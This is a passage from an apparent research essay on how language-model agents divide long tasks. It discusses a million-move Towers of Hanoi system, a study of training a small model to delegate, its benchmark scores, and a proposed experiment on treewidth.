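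Meyerson and others built a system that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves without an error. Each agent made one move and passed on the position of every disk. A puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so even in a very long task, a very short message can contain everything the next agent needs. But over a million handoffs, losing necessary information even once in every 100,000 would almost certainly spoil the result.

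### Learning what to pass up

Language models do not necessarily divide a task well. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) gave models only two tools, one to read part of a document and one to start a fresh copy of themselves with any question. Without training, several models passed on the exact question they were given or tried to read the whole document themselves. Opus 4.6 divided the document sensibly but created so many copies that answering 100 questions cost over $300.

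Sandlund then trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on examples of good delegation. For tasks where order does not matter, such as counting, each agent learned to split its part of the document in half and combine the two answers. For tasks where order matters, each agent updated a running result and passed it to the next. With only 8,000 tokens per agent, the trained model scored 0.47 on the benchmark OOLONG-synth for documents of 320,000 tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 after reading the whole document at once. At 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead, with 0.56 against 0.46, but there were only 30 questions at each length.

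Scores on individual tasks in another benchmark, RULER, fit the idea that the size of the necessary message matters. When the task was to find particular facts hidden in the document, the trained model scored 1.00 at every length. An agent doing this task has to pass on only the facts it finds. When the task was to list the most common words, the score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000. Sandlund attributes this drop to combining answers in a way that loses information. If one word occurs 30 times in each half of a document, and another occurs 50 times in one half and never in the other, the first is more common overall. But if the agents pass on only the top word from each half, the first word may be lost. To be certain of the answer, they need to pass on a count for every word that could still matter, which makes the messages much longer.

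This comes closer to counting boundary classes than to measuring treewidth, because the document divides the same way for both tasks and only the question changes. The evidence is limited, since each task had only five questions per length. Scores on another task, about frequent words, also stayed at 0.93 or above throughout, so needing counts does not always lead to failure.

### Varying treewidth alone

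No published experiment seems to have varied treewidth for language models while keeping the size of the problem fixed. The graphs of Reichman and colleagues would be a good starting point because they all have the same number of vertices and edges. One could give the whole problem to a single model, the bags of a good decomposition to a group of agents, and random parts of the same size to another group, allowing both groups the same number of calls. If treewidth is the right measure, the context the agents need should grow with the width of the graph, while adding variables at the same width should mainly increase the number of calls. Repeating the test with parity constraints on the same graphs would show whether the agents can find a shortcut when one exists.
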